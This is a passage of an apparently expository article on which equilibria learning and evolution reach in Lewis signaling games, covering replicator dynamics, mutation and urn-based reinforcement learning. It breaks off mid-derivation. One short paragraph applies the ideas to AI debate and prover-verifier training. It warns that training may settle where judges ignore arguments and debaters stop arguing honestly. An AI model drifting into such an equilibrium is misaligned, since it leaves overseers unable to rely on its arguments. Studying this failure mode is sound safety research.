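# Which equilibria learning reaches in signaling games, and what this predicts for trained debaters and provers

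## Signaling games and the problem of many equilibria

A signaling game is a model of communication in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. One player, the sender, learns something about the world and sends a signal. The other, the receiver, sees only the signal and chooses an act. Philosophers use these games to ask how a mark or sound could come to mean anything, and biologists use them to study alarm calls and other animal signals.

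Signaling games usually have several Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies from which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. In some equilibria the signals reveal everything the sender knows, in others only part of it, and in others nothing. The equilibria are fairly easy to list, but it is much harder to work out which one the players will reach.

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the version of the signaling game that most later work builds on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts his example from the American Revolution. A sexton can see whether the British redcoats are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea, and he hangs none, one or two lanterns in the belfry. Paul Revere sees only the lanterns, and must go home, warn people of an attack by land, or warn them of an attack by sea. Both men want Revere's response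 to fit what the redcoats are doing. One lantern could mean "land" and two "sea", but the opposite code would have worked just as well.

### The Lewis game and its equilibria

*Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2009) describes the general form of a Lewis game, which has N states of the world, N signals and N acts. Nature picks a state at random, with every state equally likely in the basic version. The sender observes the state and picks a signal, and the receiver observes the signal and picks an act. Exactly one act is right for each state. Both players get 1 if the receiver picks that act and 0 otherwise.

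A sender strategy assigns a signal to every state, and a receiver strategy assigns an act to every signal. Each player therefore has $N^N$ strategies, which makes 4 for two states and 27 for three. The two-state game is small enough to write out in full:

| | R1: act 1 on signal 1, act 2 on signal 2 | R2: act 2 on signal 1, act 1 on signal 2 | R3: always act 1 | R4: always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
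| **S1:** signal 1 in state 1, signal 2 in state 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **S2:** signal 2 in state 1, signal 1 in state 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **S3:** always signal 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **S4:** always signal 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each entry is the average payoff over the two states, which both players receive. With S1 and R1, the receiver takes the right act in both states, so the payoff is 1. With S1 and R2, the receiver takes the wrong act in both, so the payoff is 0. With S1 and R3, the payoff is 1/2, because the receiver takes act 1 whatever the signal, which is right only in state 1.

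The equilibria can be read off the table. At S1 with R1, and at S2 with R2, any move by one player alone lowers the payoff. These two pairs are signaling systems: every state has its own signal and the right act always follows. The four cells at the bottom right, where S3 or S4 meets R3 or R4, are equilibria too, for the weaker reason that every move by one player alone still pays 1/2. The sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal, which is total pooling. No other cell is an equilibrium. At S1 with R3, for instance, the receiver would gain by starting to listen. (There are also equilibria in mixed strategies. If half the senders use S1 and half S2, while half the receivers use R1 and half R2, everyone earns 1/2 and nobody can improve on it alone.)

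With three states a further possibility appears, partial pooling, in which the signals separate some states and lump others together. Suppose the sexton hangs one lantern (signal 1) both when the redcoats stay home (state 1) and when they come by land (state 2). When they come by sea (state 3), he hangs two lanterns (signal 2) with probability x and none (signal 3) with probability 1 − x. Revere warns of a sea attack whenever he sees two lanterns or none. On seeing one lantern he has to guess, and he goes home with probability y and warns of a land attack with probability 1 − y. If the three states are equally likely, the average payoff is

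$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,y + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-y) + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The value of x drops out because both sea signals lead to the same act, and y drops out because whatever Revere gains in one of the two lumped states he loses in the other. Skyrms points out in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* that in the same game, total pooling yields a payoff of 1/3 and a signaling system yields 1.

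This arrangement wastes a signal, because two signals mean "sea" while one lantern has to cover both "home" and "land". Yet neither man can improve it alone. If the sexton kept one lantern for "home" and used no lantern for "land", Revere would take the dark belfry to mean "sea". When Revere sees one lantern, "home" and "land" are equally likely, so he can do no better than guess. Since x and y can each take any value from 0 to 1, these equilibria fill a square. Every other choice of which two states share a signal, and which signal they share, gives another such square.

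### Strict equilibria and interchangeable codes

An equilibrium is strict if any player who deviates alone does worse. Signaling systems are strict. If the sender changes the signal for one state, the receiver does the wrong act in that state, and both players lose 1/N on average. They lose the same amount if the receiver changes the response to one signal.

No pooling equilibrium of a Lewis game is strict. Huttegger (2007) states the general result in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* that a pair of strategies is a signaling system if and only if it is a strict equilibrium. If the sender uses one signal for two states, some other signal goes unused, because there are only as many signals as states, and the receiver can change the response to the unused signal without affecting the payoff. If the sender gives every state its own signal, the receiver's only best reply is the matching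 one, and the pair is a signaling system. Mixed equilibria cannot be strict either, since a player who mixes must be indifferent between the strategies in the mix. In the lantern example, the sexton can vary x, and Revere can vary y, without lowering his payoff.

All of this depends on the players wanting the same thing. Huttegger et al. note that when interests diverge, a partial pooling equilibrium can be strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone does worse.

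Only signaling systems are strict equilibria, but there are many of them. Swapping signals in the same way in both the sender's and the receiver's strategies turns any signaling system into another with the same payoff. The sender can match N states to N signals in N! ways, and each way has one receiver strategy that fits it, so there are 2 signaling systems for two states, 6 for three and 3,628,800 for ten.

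### Lewis's account of convention

Lewis was interested in this surplus of equally good codes. In *Convention* (1969), he was answering the philosopher W. V. Quine, who doubted that language could rest on convention. The argument was that conventions are agreements, and the first speakers could not have agreed on a language without already having one. Lewis replied that a convention needs a coordination problem, not an agreement. By a coordination problem he meant a situation where interests largely coincide and there are at least two "proper" coordination equilibria. "Proper" is his word for strict, and "coordination" adds that nobody wishes anyone else had acted differently either (which is automatic when the players' payoffs are always equal). On his first, rough definition, a regularity in behavior is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers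 to conform provided the others do, because general conformity is a proper coordination equilibrium.

Driving on the right is a convention in this sense, and so is each signaling system. Pooling is not, because it is not a strict equilibrium, but a population could still be pooling. Huttegger remarks in a companion paper, *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (2007), that it is hard to see how individuals who transmit no information could reach a signaling system without communicating.

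Lewis himself argued that people find a convention through salience, meaning that one option stands out from the others. He took the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people when and where they would meet a friend in New York if the two could not consult each other. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Once a solution has worked, precedent makes it stand out the next time, so people keep choosing it.

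Critics found this inadequate for the case that matters most. Skyrms, whose objections Huttegger takes up, asked what would stand out when all the candidates are symmetric, as the N! codes are. He also asked how players who cannot yet communicate could come to share the knowledge that Lewis attributes to them. Huttegger also objects to one of Lewis's examples of a salient signal, a scarecrow sunk to its chest in quicksand to warn travelers. The signal works only on people who already take a scarecrow to stand for a person, and the theory was supposed to explain that sort of understanding.

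Pure reasoning does no better. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten built a general theory of which equilibrium rational players should choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia article observes that, for two people who want to meet at either of two equally good restaurants, the theory recommends that each pick at random. By analogy, the sender and receiver in a Lewis game would each pick a code at random. They would then match with probability 1/N in any given state, the same average success rate as under total pooling.

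The remaining possibility is that players settle on an equilibrium through experience, because they, or the population they belong to, have adjusted to what worked before. The economist Robert Sugden objects that this explanation still depends on salience, because learners must already agree on which past patterns to carry forward. The objection seems right but limited. Formal models of learning in signaling games fix in advance what counts as the same state, signal or act, and real learners have to get these classifications from somewhere. But a model that assumes them can still leave open which signal goes with which state, or whether the signals come to carry any information at all.

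### Evolutionary stability

One way to bring adjustment in without modeling it in detail is to ask which strategies could resist invasion. Imagine a large population in which everyone plays sender half the time and receiver half the time. A strategy s now has a sender part and a receiver part, and π(s, t) is the average payoff to s when it meets t. Then s is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy t, one of two conditions holds:

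- π(s, s) > π(t, s), so the invader does worse against the natives than they do against each other; or
- π(s, s) = π(t, s) and π(s, t) > π(t, t), so the invader ties against the natives, but the natives do better against the invader than it does against itself.

The economist Karl Wärneryd proved in 1993 that the evolutionarily stable strategies in a Lewis game are exactly the signaling systems. In the two-state table, if the natives pool by always sending signal 1 and always doing act 1 (S3 with R3), a few invaders can use the signaling system S1 with R1. Natives earn 1/2 against everyone, and invaders earn 1/2 against natives. But invaders earn 1 against each other, so they earn more on average and spread. Wärneryd also showed that no other pure strategy is even neutrally stable, a weaker condition that allows natives and invaders to earn the same against invaders.

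Huttegger and colleagues warn that Wärneryd's result does not show that signaling systems must always evolve, because it covers only populations in which everyone plays the same pure strategy. A mixed population can resist invaders even when each of its parts could be invaded on its own. Return to the partial pooling square, and consider the plain code in which state 1 gets signal 1 and act 1, state 2 gets signal 2 and act 2, and so on. At the corner where x = 0 and y = 1, invaders with this code earn 2/3 against the natives, the same as the natives earn, and 1 against each other, so they spread. At the opposite corner they earn only 1/3 against the natives. Now let half the senders and half the receivers come from each of those two corners. The invaders average 1/2 against this population, while the natives still earn 2/3. A few invaders rarely meet each other, so the 1 they earn when they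 do is not enough to close the gap. Each of the other corners can be overturned by a different signaling system, but none of these systems can invade the middle of the square.

### Stability, attractors and basins

To go further, we have to specify how behavior changes over time. We can then distinguish four properties of an equilibrium that do not always occur together. The changes in behavior are like the motion of a marble through honey over uneven ground, so slow that the marble has no momentum and only follows the slope. The marble's position represents what everyone is currently doing, and the slope represents the push of learning or selection.

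An equilibrium *exists* wherever the ground is level, since a marble placed exactly there will stay. This includes the top of a hill, where the slightest nudge sends the marble away. An equilibrium is *stable* if a marble nudged slightly away from it stays nearby, as on the flat floor of a trough, where it may come to rest an inch from where it started. It is an *attractor* if a marble released anywhere close by returns to it, as at the bottom of a bowl. Its *basin of attraction* is all the ground, near or far, from which marbles end up there. A narrow hole in a wide plain is an attractor with a small basin if marbles on most of the plain roll elsewhere.

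Sets of equilibria can have these properties too. Huttegger and colleagues studied the partial pooling square under the replicator dynamics, a standard model in which strategies with above-average payoffs spread. Points in the square's interior are stable, but a signaling system can invade at the corners, so the square as a whole is not an attractor. Unusually, it still has a basin, because a non-negligible share of nearby starting points lead to its interior. Someone who checked only for attractors would find only signaling systems and would wrongly expect perfect communication every time.

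How often learning reaches each equilibrium also depends on where populations start. Researchers often draw starting points at random from all possible populations and report the share that ends at each equilibrium. These shares are a fair forecast only for a population that begins with no particular habits. If a population starts out ignoring its signals or using half of a code, its outcome depends on which equilibrium's basin of attraction it starts in.

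### The question of equilibrium selection

Game theorists call the general problem equilibrium selection. In learning, the problem is to determine where play ends, given a learning rule and a starting point. The answer can change with the rule even when the game stays the same, because the rule determines where play goes from each starting point.

Which of the N! perfect codes emerges in a Lewis game depends on accidents of the starting point, but the players do equally well with any of them, since each gives a payoff of 1. If play stops at partial or total pooling instead, the payoff is lower and can be as low as 1/N.

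The same question arises for some methods of training AI. In debate, two AI models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. In a prover-verifier game, one model, the prover, tries to convince a weaker verifier that its answer is correct. Theorems about these protocols describe what happens at an equilibrium in which honest argument wins. But training starts from a particular model and adjusts it according to reward, so it could end at a different equilibrium, such as one where the judge has learned to ignore the arguments and the debaters have no reason to make good ones.

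## Proofs about evolving populations with common interests

Predicting which equilibrium a population reaches requires equations for how fast each strategy spreads. The standard choice is the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Biologists use these equations to model natural selection, with reproductive success as the payoff. Huttegger points out that they can also describe learning by imitation, because people who copy whoever is doing well change a population in much the same way.

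### The replicator equations

Take two very large populations, one of senders and one of receivers, whose members meet at random. Let $s_i$ be the share of senders who use strategy $S_i$, and $r_j$ the share of receivers who use $R_j$. Write $u(S_i)$ for the average payoff to $S_i$ against the current receivers, $u(R_j)$ for the average payoff to $R_j$ against the current senders, and $\bar u$ for the average payoff overall. Both populations have the same $\bar u$, since sender and receiver always earn the same. Then

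$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = s_i\,[u(S_i) - \bar u], \qquad \frac{dr_j}{dt} = r_j\,[u(R_j) - \bar u].$$

If a strategy earns 0.1 more than the average, its share of the population grows by about 10% per unit of time. An unused strategy stays at zero because the equations don't introduce new strategies.

Now differentiate the average payoff. Substituting the equations above gives

$$\frac{d\bar u}{dt} = \sum_i s_i\,[u(S_i) - \bar u]^2 + \sum_j r_j\,[u(R_j) - \bar u]^2.$$

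The first sum is the variance of payoffs among senders and the second is the variance among receivers. Neither can be negative, so the average payoff rises until every strategy in use has the same payoff. The shares then stop changing, and the population is at a rest point. The rise depends on common interests, because when senders shift toward a strategy with a higher payoff, they raise the receivers' payoff by the same amount. If interests conflicted, that shift could lower the receivers' payoff.

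The population therefore cannot cycle, because its average payoff rises along the whole path and can never return to an earlier value. In fact, every path settles at some rest point, so the remaining question is which rest points are stable.

### Two equally likely states

In the two-state game, each population has the four strategies in the payoff table. Two use a code (S1 and S2, or R1 and R2), and two ignore the state or the signal. Testing a rest point means calculating how fast each small disturbance to it grows or shrinks. These rates are called eigenvalues. A disturbance dies away if its eigenvalue is negative and grows if it is positive. If the eigenvalue is zero, this first calculation does not show whether the disturbance eventually grows or shrinks.

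At the signaling system S1 with R1, everyone earns 1. A few S2 senders would earn 0, so their share would shrink at rate 1. A few S3 or S4 senders would earn 1/2, so their share would shrink at rate 1/2. The same holds for receivers, so the eigenvalues are −1 (twice) and −1/2 (four times). All are negative, so each signaling system is an attractor.

Huttegger and colleagues found that all the other rest points are unstable. If every sender uses S1 and every receiver uses R2, the act is always wrong. The population stays there only because no better strategy is present, and any newcomer would earn more. In a pooling state, all the senders use S3 or S4, so the signals carry no information. If R1 receivers outnumber R2 receivers even slightly, a few S1 senders would earn more than 1/2 and spread, as would S2 senders if R2 receivers were more common. When the two kinds of receiver are exactly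 balanced, every eigenvalue is zero, but a few S1 senders and R1 receivers who arrive together can still invade, because they do better with each other than the existing population does.

A short calculation shows where the paths go. Let $a = s_1 - s_2$ be the lead of the first code among senders, and $b = r_1 - r_2$ its lead among receivers. From the payoff table,

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{b}{2}\,(s_1 + s_2 - a^2), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = \frac{a}{2}\,(r_1 + r_2 - b^2).$$

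Both brackets are positive as long as all the strategies are present, so each lead rises when the other is positive and falls when it is negative. If both leads are positive, both keep growing. The average payoff, $1/2 + ab/2$, is then above 1/2. Strategies that ignore the state or the signal earn exactly 1/2, so they die out and the first code takes over. If both leads are negative, the second code takes over in the same way.

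If the leads have opposite signs, both shrink toward zero. Normally one reaches zero first and changes sign, after which both have the same sign and the population moves toward a code. The population ends up pooling only if both leads reach zero together. The starting points for which this happens have zero volume in the space of all populations, so almost every starting point leads to a signaling system. Huttegger proved the same for a single population whose members play both roles, and noted that by symmetry the two codes have basins of equal size.

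### Why three states are different

With three states, each population has 27 strategies. Signaling systems are still the only attractors, but some starting points no longer lead to them. In simulations by Huttegger and colleagues, about one in twenty random starts ended at partial pooling. These populations might still have been moving very slowly toward a signaling system when the simulations stopped, so the result needed a proof.

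In the square of partial pooling equilibria, senders use signal 1 in states 1 and 2, and signal 2 or 3 in state 3. The coordinate $x$ is the share of senders who use signal 2 in state 3, and $y$ is the share of receivers who take act 1 on signal 1. Everyone earns 2/3 throughout the square, so selection favors none of the strategies in use and every point is a rest point.

The danger comes from strategies outside the square. Consider the plain code, in which state 1 gets signal 1 and act 1, and so on. A sender who uses it earns $(1+y)/3$ against the natives, and a receiver who uses it earns $(2-x)/3$. Subtracting the natives' 2/3 gives the rates at which these newcomers grow:

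$$-\tfrac{1}{3}(1-y) \ \text{ for senders}, \qquad -\tfrac{1}{3}x \ \text{ for receivers}.$$

Both rates are zero at the corner where $x=0$ and $y=1$, the only one this code can invade, and negative everywhere in the interior. The same calculation, with the signals or acts swapped, applies to the signaling systems that can invade the other three corners. At the centre, where $x$ and $y$ are both 1/2, all the newcomers' rates equal −1/6.

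These are the transversal eigenvalues, the ones for movement off the square. The two eigenvalues for movement within the square are zero, because nothing pushes the population from one point on the square to another. Near the interior, a population that approaches the square does not drift along it to a corner and then escape to a signaling system, a possibility that Huttegger and colleagues considered. Only outsiders can create payoff differences among the natives, and the outsiders' share shrinks exponentially. The total distance the population can drift is therefore finite, and small if there were few outsiders to begin with, so the population stops before it reaches a corner.

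Starting points close to the square's interior therefore form a region of positive volume from which the population ends in the square. Starting points close to a corner can lead to a signaling system, no matter how near the square they are. The square therefore has a basin of attraction but is not an attractor.

### Two routes to the proof

The eigenvalues of −1/6 come from a restricted game with six sender and six receiver strategies. Two authors independently proved the result for the full game.

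Huttegger used a single population in which each type pairs a sender strategy with a receiver strategy, so three states give 729 types. Four of these types are native to the square. Any non-native sender strategy matches at most two of the three states against either kind of native receiver, so it earns at most 2/3. If it earns 2/3 against one kind, it earns less against the other, so it earns strictly less than 2/3 against any mixture of the two. Similar reasoning applies to receiver strategies. The eigenvalues for non-native types are therefore all negative, and the remaining ones are zero.

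Zero eigenvalues usually don't determine whether a rest point is stable, so Huttegger used the center manifold theorem. It guarantees that nearby paths are drawn to a surface, the center manifold, on which the slow part of the motion takes place. Here the surface consists of the natives' own rest points, so nothing moves on it, and nearby paths converge to it and stop. Huttegger extended the argument to any larger number of states. It also covers populations in which individuals randomize, provided the number of randomized strategies is finite.

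*Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system* (Pawlowitsch, 2008) instead characterizes every neutrally stable strategy of the game, meaning those that mutants may match but cannot outdo. By a theorem of Bomze (2002), when both players always receive the same payoff, a strategy is neutrally stable if and only if it is stable under the replicator dynamics, meaning that populations that start near it stay near it.

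An equilibrium passes Pawlowitsch's test when it avoids two kinds of waste:

- There must not be both a signal that nobody sends and an act that nobody takes. Otherwise a mutant could use the idle signal to call for the missing act, losing nothing against the natives and gaining against its own kind.
- No two states may share the same two signals in parallel, with senders and receivers mixing over both. A mutant could assign one signal to each state and again gain against its own kind.

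*Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language* (Pawlowitsch, 2006), the earlier working-paper version, describes the result using homonyms (one signal for several states) and synonyms (several signals for one state). A language can keep both, provided they do not involve the same states and signals. In the square, signal 1 is a homonym for states 1 and 2, and signals 2 and 3 are synonyms for state 3.

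Huttegger's and Pawlowitsch's methods give slightly different answers on the border of the square. On the edges, excluding the corners, either one signal is never used or one act is never taken, but not both. These points are still neutrally stable, although outsiders can do as well as the existing population there and Huttegger's eigenvalue argument does not apply. Only the four corners fail Pawlowitsch's test for neutral stability.

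Stable equilibria can have low payoffs. Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008), in *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*, describe a family of equilibria in which one state has $n-1$ synonyms and the other $n-1$ states all share the one remaining signal. These equilibria have the same stability properties as the square, but their payoff is only $2/n$. With ten states that is 0.2, against 1 for a signaling system and 0.1 for total pooling. The proofs show that such sets have basins of positive volume but not how large the basins are, so they could be too small to matter in practice.

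Huttegger's *Robustness in Signaling Games* (2007) extends the basic findings to several other evolutionary dynamics, so these findings do not depend on the exact form of the replicator equations.

### Unequal states

The good result for two states needs the states to be equally likely. Skyrms gives an example in which state 1 occurs 90% of the time, so receivers who always take act 1 earn 0.9. Suppose all receivers do this, while half the senders always send signal 1 and half always send signal 2. A few senders who start to signal the state would still earn 0.9 like everyone else, because nobody is listening. A few receivers who start to listen would earn only 0.5, because the signals they hear are unrelated to the state, and they would die out.

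In the equally likely case, ignoring the signals also pays 0.5, so the first listeners lose nothing. That is the gap through which signaling gets in, and it closes as soon as one state is more likely than the other. To see how wide the pooling region becomes, let $p > 1/2$ be the probability of the common state, and suppose a share $f$ of senders use code S1 and the rest use S2. A receiver earns $f$ by following the first code, $1-f$ by following the second, and $p$ by ignoring both. Ignoring the signals is best as long as

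$$1-p \le f \le p.$$

This range covers every mix from 10% to 90% at $p = 0.9$ and shrinks to the half-and-half mix at $p = 1/2$. Hofbauer and Huttegger show that the points strictly inside the range are stable and attract a set of starting points with positive volume. So total pooling, which is unstable when the two states are equally likely, is a possible end point at any other probability.

As the common state becomes more common, pooling becomes more likely but loses less payoff (0.1 in Skyrms's example). The outcome depends on each state's probability multiplied by the payoff for the right act in that state. If the right act in the rare state were worth nine times as much, both states would carry equal weight and almost every starting point would again lead to a signaling system. Skyrms mentions predators, which may be rare but are dangerous to ignore.

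Signaling costs can also keep a population in a pooling equilibrium. Jäger (2008), in *Evolutionary stability conditions for signaling games with costly signals*, analyzes a game with two states, which have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and two signals, one free and one that costs 0.1. Suppose senders always use the free signal and receivers answer it with the act that suits the common state. If more than 90% of receivers would answer the costly signal with the same act, a sender who tried it in the rare state would succeed less than 10% of the time, too seldom to cover the cost. The average payoff is then 0.75, although the better of the two signaling systems would yield 0.975. Jäger proves that suboptimal equilibria of this kind also attract a positive volume of starting points.

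All these results assume that individuals meet at random. If they tend to meet their own type, as relatives or neighbors might, new signalers benefit from each other sooner. Skyrms considers two states with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and a single population in which everyone plays both roles. Signaling mutants earn 1 with their own kind and an average of 0.65 with the natives, who earn 0.8. The mutants therefore spread once a little over 40% of their meetings are with their own kind. Unless one state is certain, there is always some rate of meeting their own kind at which the mutants spread.

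### What a little mutation changes

Any stable set made up entirely of rest points is suspect because selection exerts no force along it. An extra force much too weak to matter elsewhere can therefore decide what happens there. In the marble example, the marble stays wherever it stops on the flat floor of the trough, but the slightest tilt sends it to one end. Mathematicians call such a system structurally unstable, meaning that a tiny change to the equations can change the overall pattern of outcomes.

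Chance alone could have this effect. Huttegger notes that a population in the square may move under neutral drift, the random change in shares that occurs when all strategies do equally well. If it reaches a corner, a signaling system can invade. Mutation is more systematic and easier to analyze. It can represent biological mutation, mistakes or deliberate experiments.

Huttegger and colleagues let a fraction $\mu$ of each strategy's offspring switch to a strategy drawn at random from all $n$, with equal chances. The equation for senders becomes

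$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = s_i\,[(1-\mu)\,u(S_i) - \bar u] + \frac{\mu}{n}\,\bar u,$$

and the receivers follow a similar one. With two equally likely states, the whole set of pooling equilibria collapses to a single point at which all four strategies are equally common. No selection acts on the pooling set, so mutation is free to even out the shares.

Near this uninformative point, mutation pulls each code's lead back toward zero at rate $\mu/2$, while selection makes each population's lead grow in response to the other's at rate $(1-\mu)/4$. When the two leads are equal, they grow together at the rate

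$$\frac{1-\mu}{4} - \frac{\mu}{2} = \frac{1-3\mu}{4},$$

which is positive whenever $\mu$ is below 1/3. For any smaller mutation rate, then, the uninformative point is unstable and almost every start leads close to a signaling system. The code is no longer perfect, because mutants keep appearing. At a mutation rate of 1%, about 98.7% of each population follow it.

Unequal states are harder. Hofbauer and Huttegger use a slightly different equation with separate mutation rates, $\varepsilon$ for senders and $\delta$ for receivers:

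$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = s_i\,[u(S_i) - \bar u] + \varepsilon\,(1 - n s_i), \qquad \frac{dr_j}{dt} = r_j\,[u(R_j) - \bar u] + \delta\,(1 - n r_j).$$

Cycles remain impossible, because a modified average still rises along every path:

$$V = \bar u + \varepsilon \sum_i \log s_i + \delta \sum_j \log r_j.$$

The logarithms fall without limit as any share approaches zero, so no strategy ever disappears.

For small mutation rates, they found a rest point near the old pooling equilibria at which the four sender strategies are equally common and nearly all receivers take the common act. With $q = 1-p$ for the probability of the rare state, this point is an attractor if

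$$\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon} < \frac{2(p-q)^2}{p^2+q^2}.$$

If the two populations mutate equally fast, the switch comes at a probability of about 0.79. Below that, pooling is unstable. Above it, pooling keeps a basin of its own. At $p = 0.9$ receivers would have to mutate about 1.56 times as fast as senders to make pooling unstable. The right-hand side never exceeds 2, so receivers who mutate at least twice as fast are enough for any pair of probabilities. (That almost every start then reaches a signaling system is proved only for a reduced version of the game. For the full game it rests on numerical evidence that no other rest points exist.)

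It makes sense that the ratio matters more than the overall amount of mutation. Mutation among senders keeps mixing the two codes, which makes the signals uninformative. Mutation among receivers produces a few who respond to the signals, and they reward any sender who happens to be informative. If receivers experiment too rarely, any small lead one code gains among senders disappears before receivers respond to it. Hofbauer and Huttegger give the example of two species in which the receivers have much longer generations than the senders.

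### Mutation with three states

For three equally likely states, Huttegger and colleagues could analyze only part of the game. They kept the four strategies of one partial pooling square and those of the four signaling systems that threaten its corners, six for each population. With 1% mutation, the square collapses to a point just off its centre, where each of the pooling strategies has a share of about 0.487. This point is a saddle, with two positive eigenvalues of about 0.003 and the rest negative, so the population approaches it from most directions but eventually leaves along others. They conjectured that in the full game, too, small mutation leaves only the signaling systems stable, and their simulations supported this.

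Hofbauer and Huttegger proved much of this in *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* (2015). They reduced the problem from 52 dimensions to 12 by tracking how senders respond to each state and receivers to each signal, instead of the shares of 27 complete strategies. They proved that for small mutation rates there is a rest point near the centre of each partial pooling square, and that it is unstable whatever the ratio of the two rates. It has two positive eigenvalues if neither rate is more than twice the other, and one otherwise.

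The approximations in their proof also explain why no ratio can rescue partial pooling. Signals 2 and 3 are synonyms for state 3. Receivers sometimes mutate and misread them, and selection corrects these mistakes less strongly for the signal that is sent less often. This makes the rarer signal less reliable, so senders use it even less. Mutation among senders pushes the two signals back toward equal use. Close to the centre, the difference in their use grows at a rate of about $4\delta - 2\varepsilon$.

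The mirror image of this process occurs for signal 1, which receivers answer with either act 1 or act 2. The difference between those two acts grows at a rate of about $4\varepsilon - 2\delta$. The first rate is positive if $\delta > \varepsilon/2$ and the second if $\varepsilon > \delta/2$, so at least one is always positive. The population therefore moves toward an edge or corner of the square, where an unused signal or act lets a signaling system invade.

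Escape is slow, however. If both mutation rates are 0.001, the difference grows at a rate of 0.002, so it takes about 500 units of time to increase by a factor of 2.7. Outsiders near the centre shrink by that factor in about 2 units. A population can thus fall into partial pooling quickly and stay there for a long time, especially if the mutation rate is small. Even if partial pooling is unstable in the equations, an observer may still see it after any realistic number of generations.

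In their 2015 proof, Hofbauer and Huttegger showed that the partial pooling points they found are unstable, but not that they had found them all. When the mutation rates differ by more than a factor of two, for instance, further rest points appear near equilibria with an idle signal, and these are also unstable. For similar rates, they know of 31 rest points, of which only the six near signaling systems are stable. If each rest point is counted as +1 or −1 according to its number of positive eigenvalues, a topological rule requires the total to be 1. The known points meet this requirement, and numerical searches found no others. Any missing points would have to add up to 0, so the conjecture that the list is complete looks plausible, but it has not been proved.

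These results also assume equally likely states. With three or more states of unequal probability, Hofbauer and Huttegger expect, but have not proved, that some starting points will fail to lead to a signaling system even with mutation. As with two states, receivers can do well by ignoring the signals when one act is the best guess without information.

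## Proofs about two individuals who learn by reinforcement

The replicator equations describe populations so large that chance averages out. But when two individuals develop a code by playing together repeatedly, a few lucky successes early on can affect all their later play. The best-studied rule for such learners is Roth-Erev reinforcement, in which a learner chooses each action with probability proportional to the total reward that action has earned so far. If one action has earned 30 and the only other has earned 10, the learner chooses the first with probability 3/4.

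The economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev used the rule in 1995 to model how people learn in games. Wechsler, Shearer and Erk (2025), in *The Emergence of Grammar through Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it fits two well-documented features of human and animal learning: rewarded behavior becomes more frequent, and learning is fast at first and then slows down. To follow the rule, learners only have to keep track of their own rewards, and they need not know that they are playing a game.

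### Signaling with urns

In a signaling game, the rule is easiest to picture with urns. The sender has one urn for each state, filled with balls labeled with signals. The receiver has one urn for each signal, filled with balls labeled with acts. Every urn starts with one ball of each label. A round then goes as follows:

1. Nature picks a state. The sender draws a ball from the urn for that state and sends the signal on the ball.
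2. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for that signal and takes the act on the ball.
3. Both players put their balls back. If the act was right, each player also adds another ball with the same label to the same urn. If it was wrong, the urns stay as they were.

Here are three possible rounds with two equally likely states, 1 and 2, and two signals, A and B. "1A" means the number of A balls in the sender's urn for state 1.

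| Round | State | Signal | Act | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B | Chance of success in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.500 |
| 1 | 2 | A | 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 37/72 ≈ 0.514 |
| 2 | 1 | A | 2 (wrong) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 37/72 ≈ 0.514 |
| 3 | 1 | B | 1 (right) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5/9 ≈ 0.556 |

After the lucky success in round 1, the sender picks A in state 2 with probability 2/3, and the receiver chooses act 2 after A with the same probability. In round 2 the state is 1 and the sender happens to draw A, so the receiver's preference for act 2 makes the failure more likely. After round 3, both players lean toward the code in which A means state 2 and B means state 1.

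The table can leave out the receiver's urns because they mirror the sender's. Whenever the sender adds an A ball to the urn for state 2, the receiver adds an "act 2" ball to the urn for A, so the two counts are always equal. Let $n_{ij}$ be this shared count for state $i$ and signal $j$, and let $n_i$ and $n_j$ be the total numbers of balls in the urns for state $i$ and signal $j$. With $N$ equally likely states, the chance of success is

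$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{n_{ij}}{n_i}\cdot\frac{n_{ij}}{n_j}.$$

The fraction $n_{ij}/n_i$ is the probability that the sender uses signal $j$ in state $i$, and $n_{ij}/n_j$ is the probability that the receiver answers with the right act.

### Two equally likely states

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) proved in *Learning to signal* that with two equally likely states, these learners reach a signaling system with probability one. The share of successful rounds tends to 100%, and each of the two signaling systems emerges with probability 1/2. Changing the urns' starting contents changes these odds, but the learners still reach one of the two systems, provided that every urn starts with some of each kind of ball.

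The proof compares the urns with a differential equation, a method called stochastic approximation. Let $T$ be the total number of balls in the sender's urns, and let $x_{ij}=n_{ij}/T$ be the share that belongs to state $i$ and signal $j$. Each success adds one ball, which shifts these shares by at most about $1/T$. Early shifts are large and erratic. Once the sender has 10,000 balls, though, a success moves each share by less than 0.0001, and it takes many rounds for the shares to change noticeably. Over that many rounds good and bad luck largely cancel, which leaves the average movement. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, write the equation for this movement as

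$$\frac{dx_{ij}}{dt}=x_{ij}\left(\frac{x_{ij}}{x_i x_j}-H\right),\qquad H=\sum_{i,j}\frac{x_{ij}^2}{x_i x_j},$$

where $x_i=n_i/T$ and $x_j=n_j/T$. This is a form of replicator equation. Each pairing of a state with a signal behaves like a strategy in a population, and its share grows if its payoff, $x_{ij}/(x_i x_j)$, is above the average, $H$. The chance of success is $H/N$.

For two states, Argiento et al. track the quantity

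$$Q=x_{1A}\,x_{2B}-x_{1B}\,x_{2A}.$$

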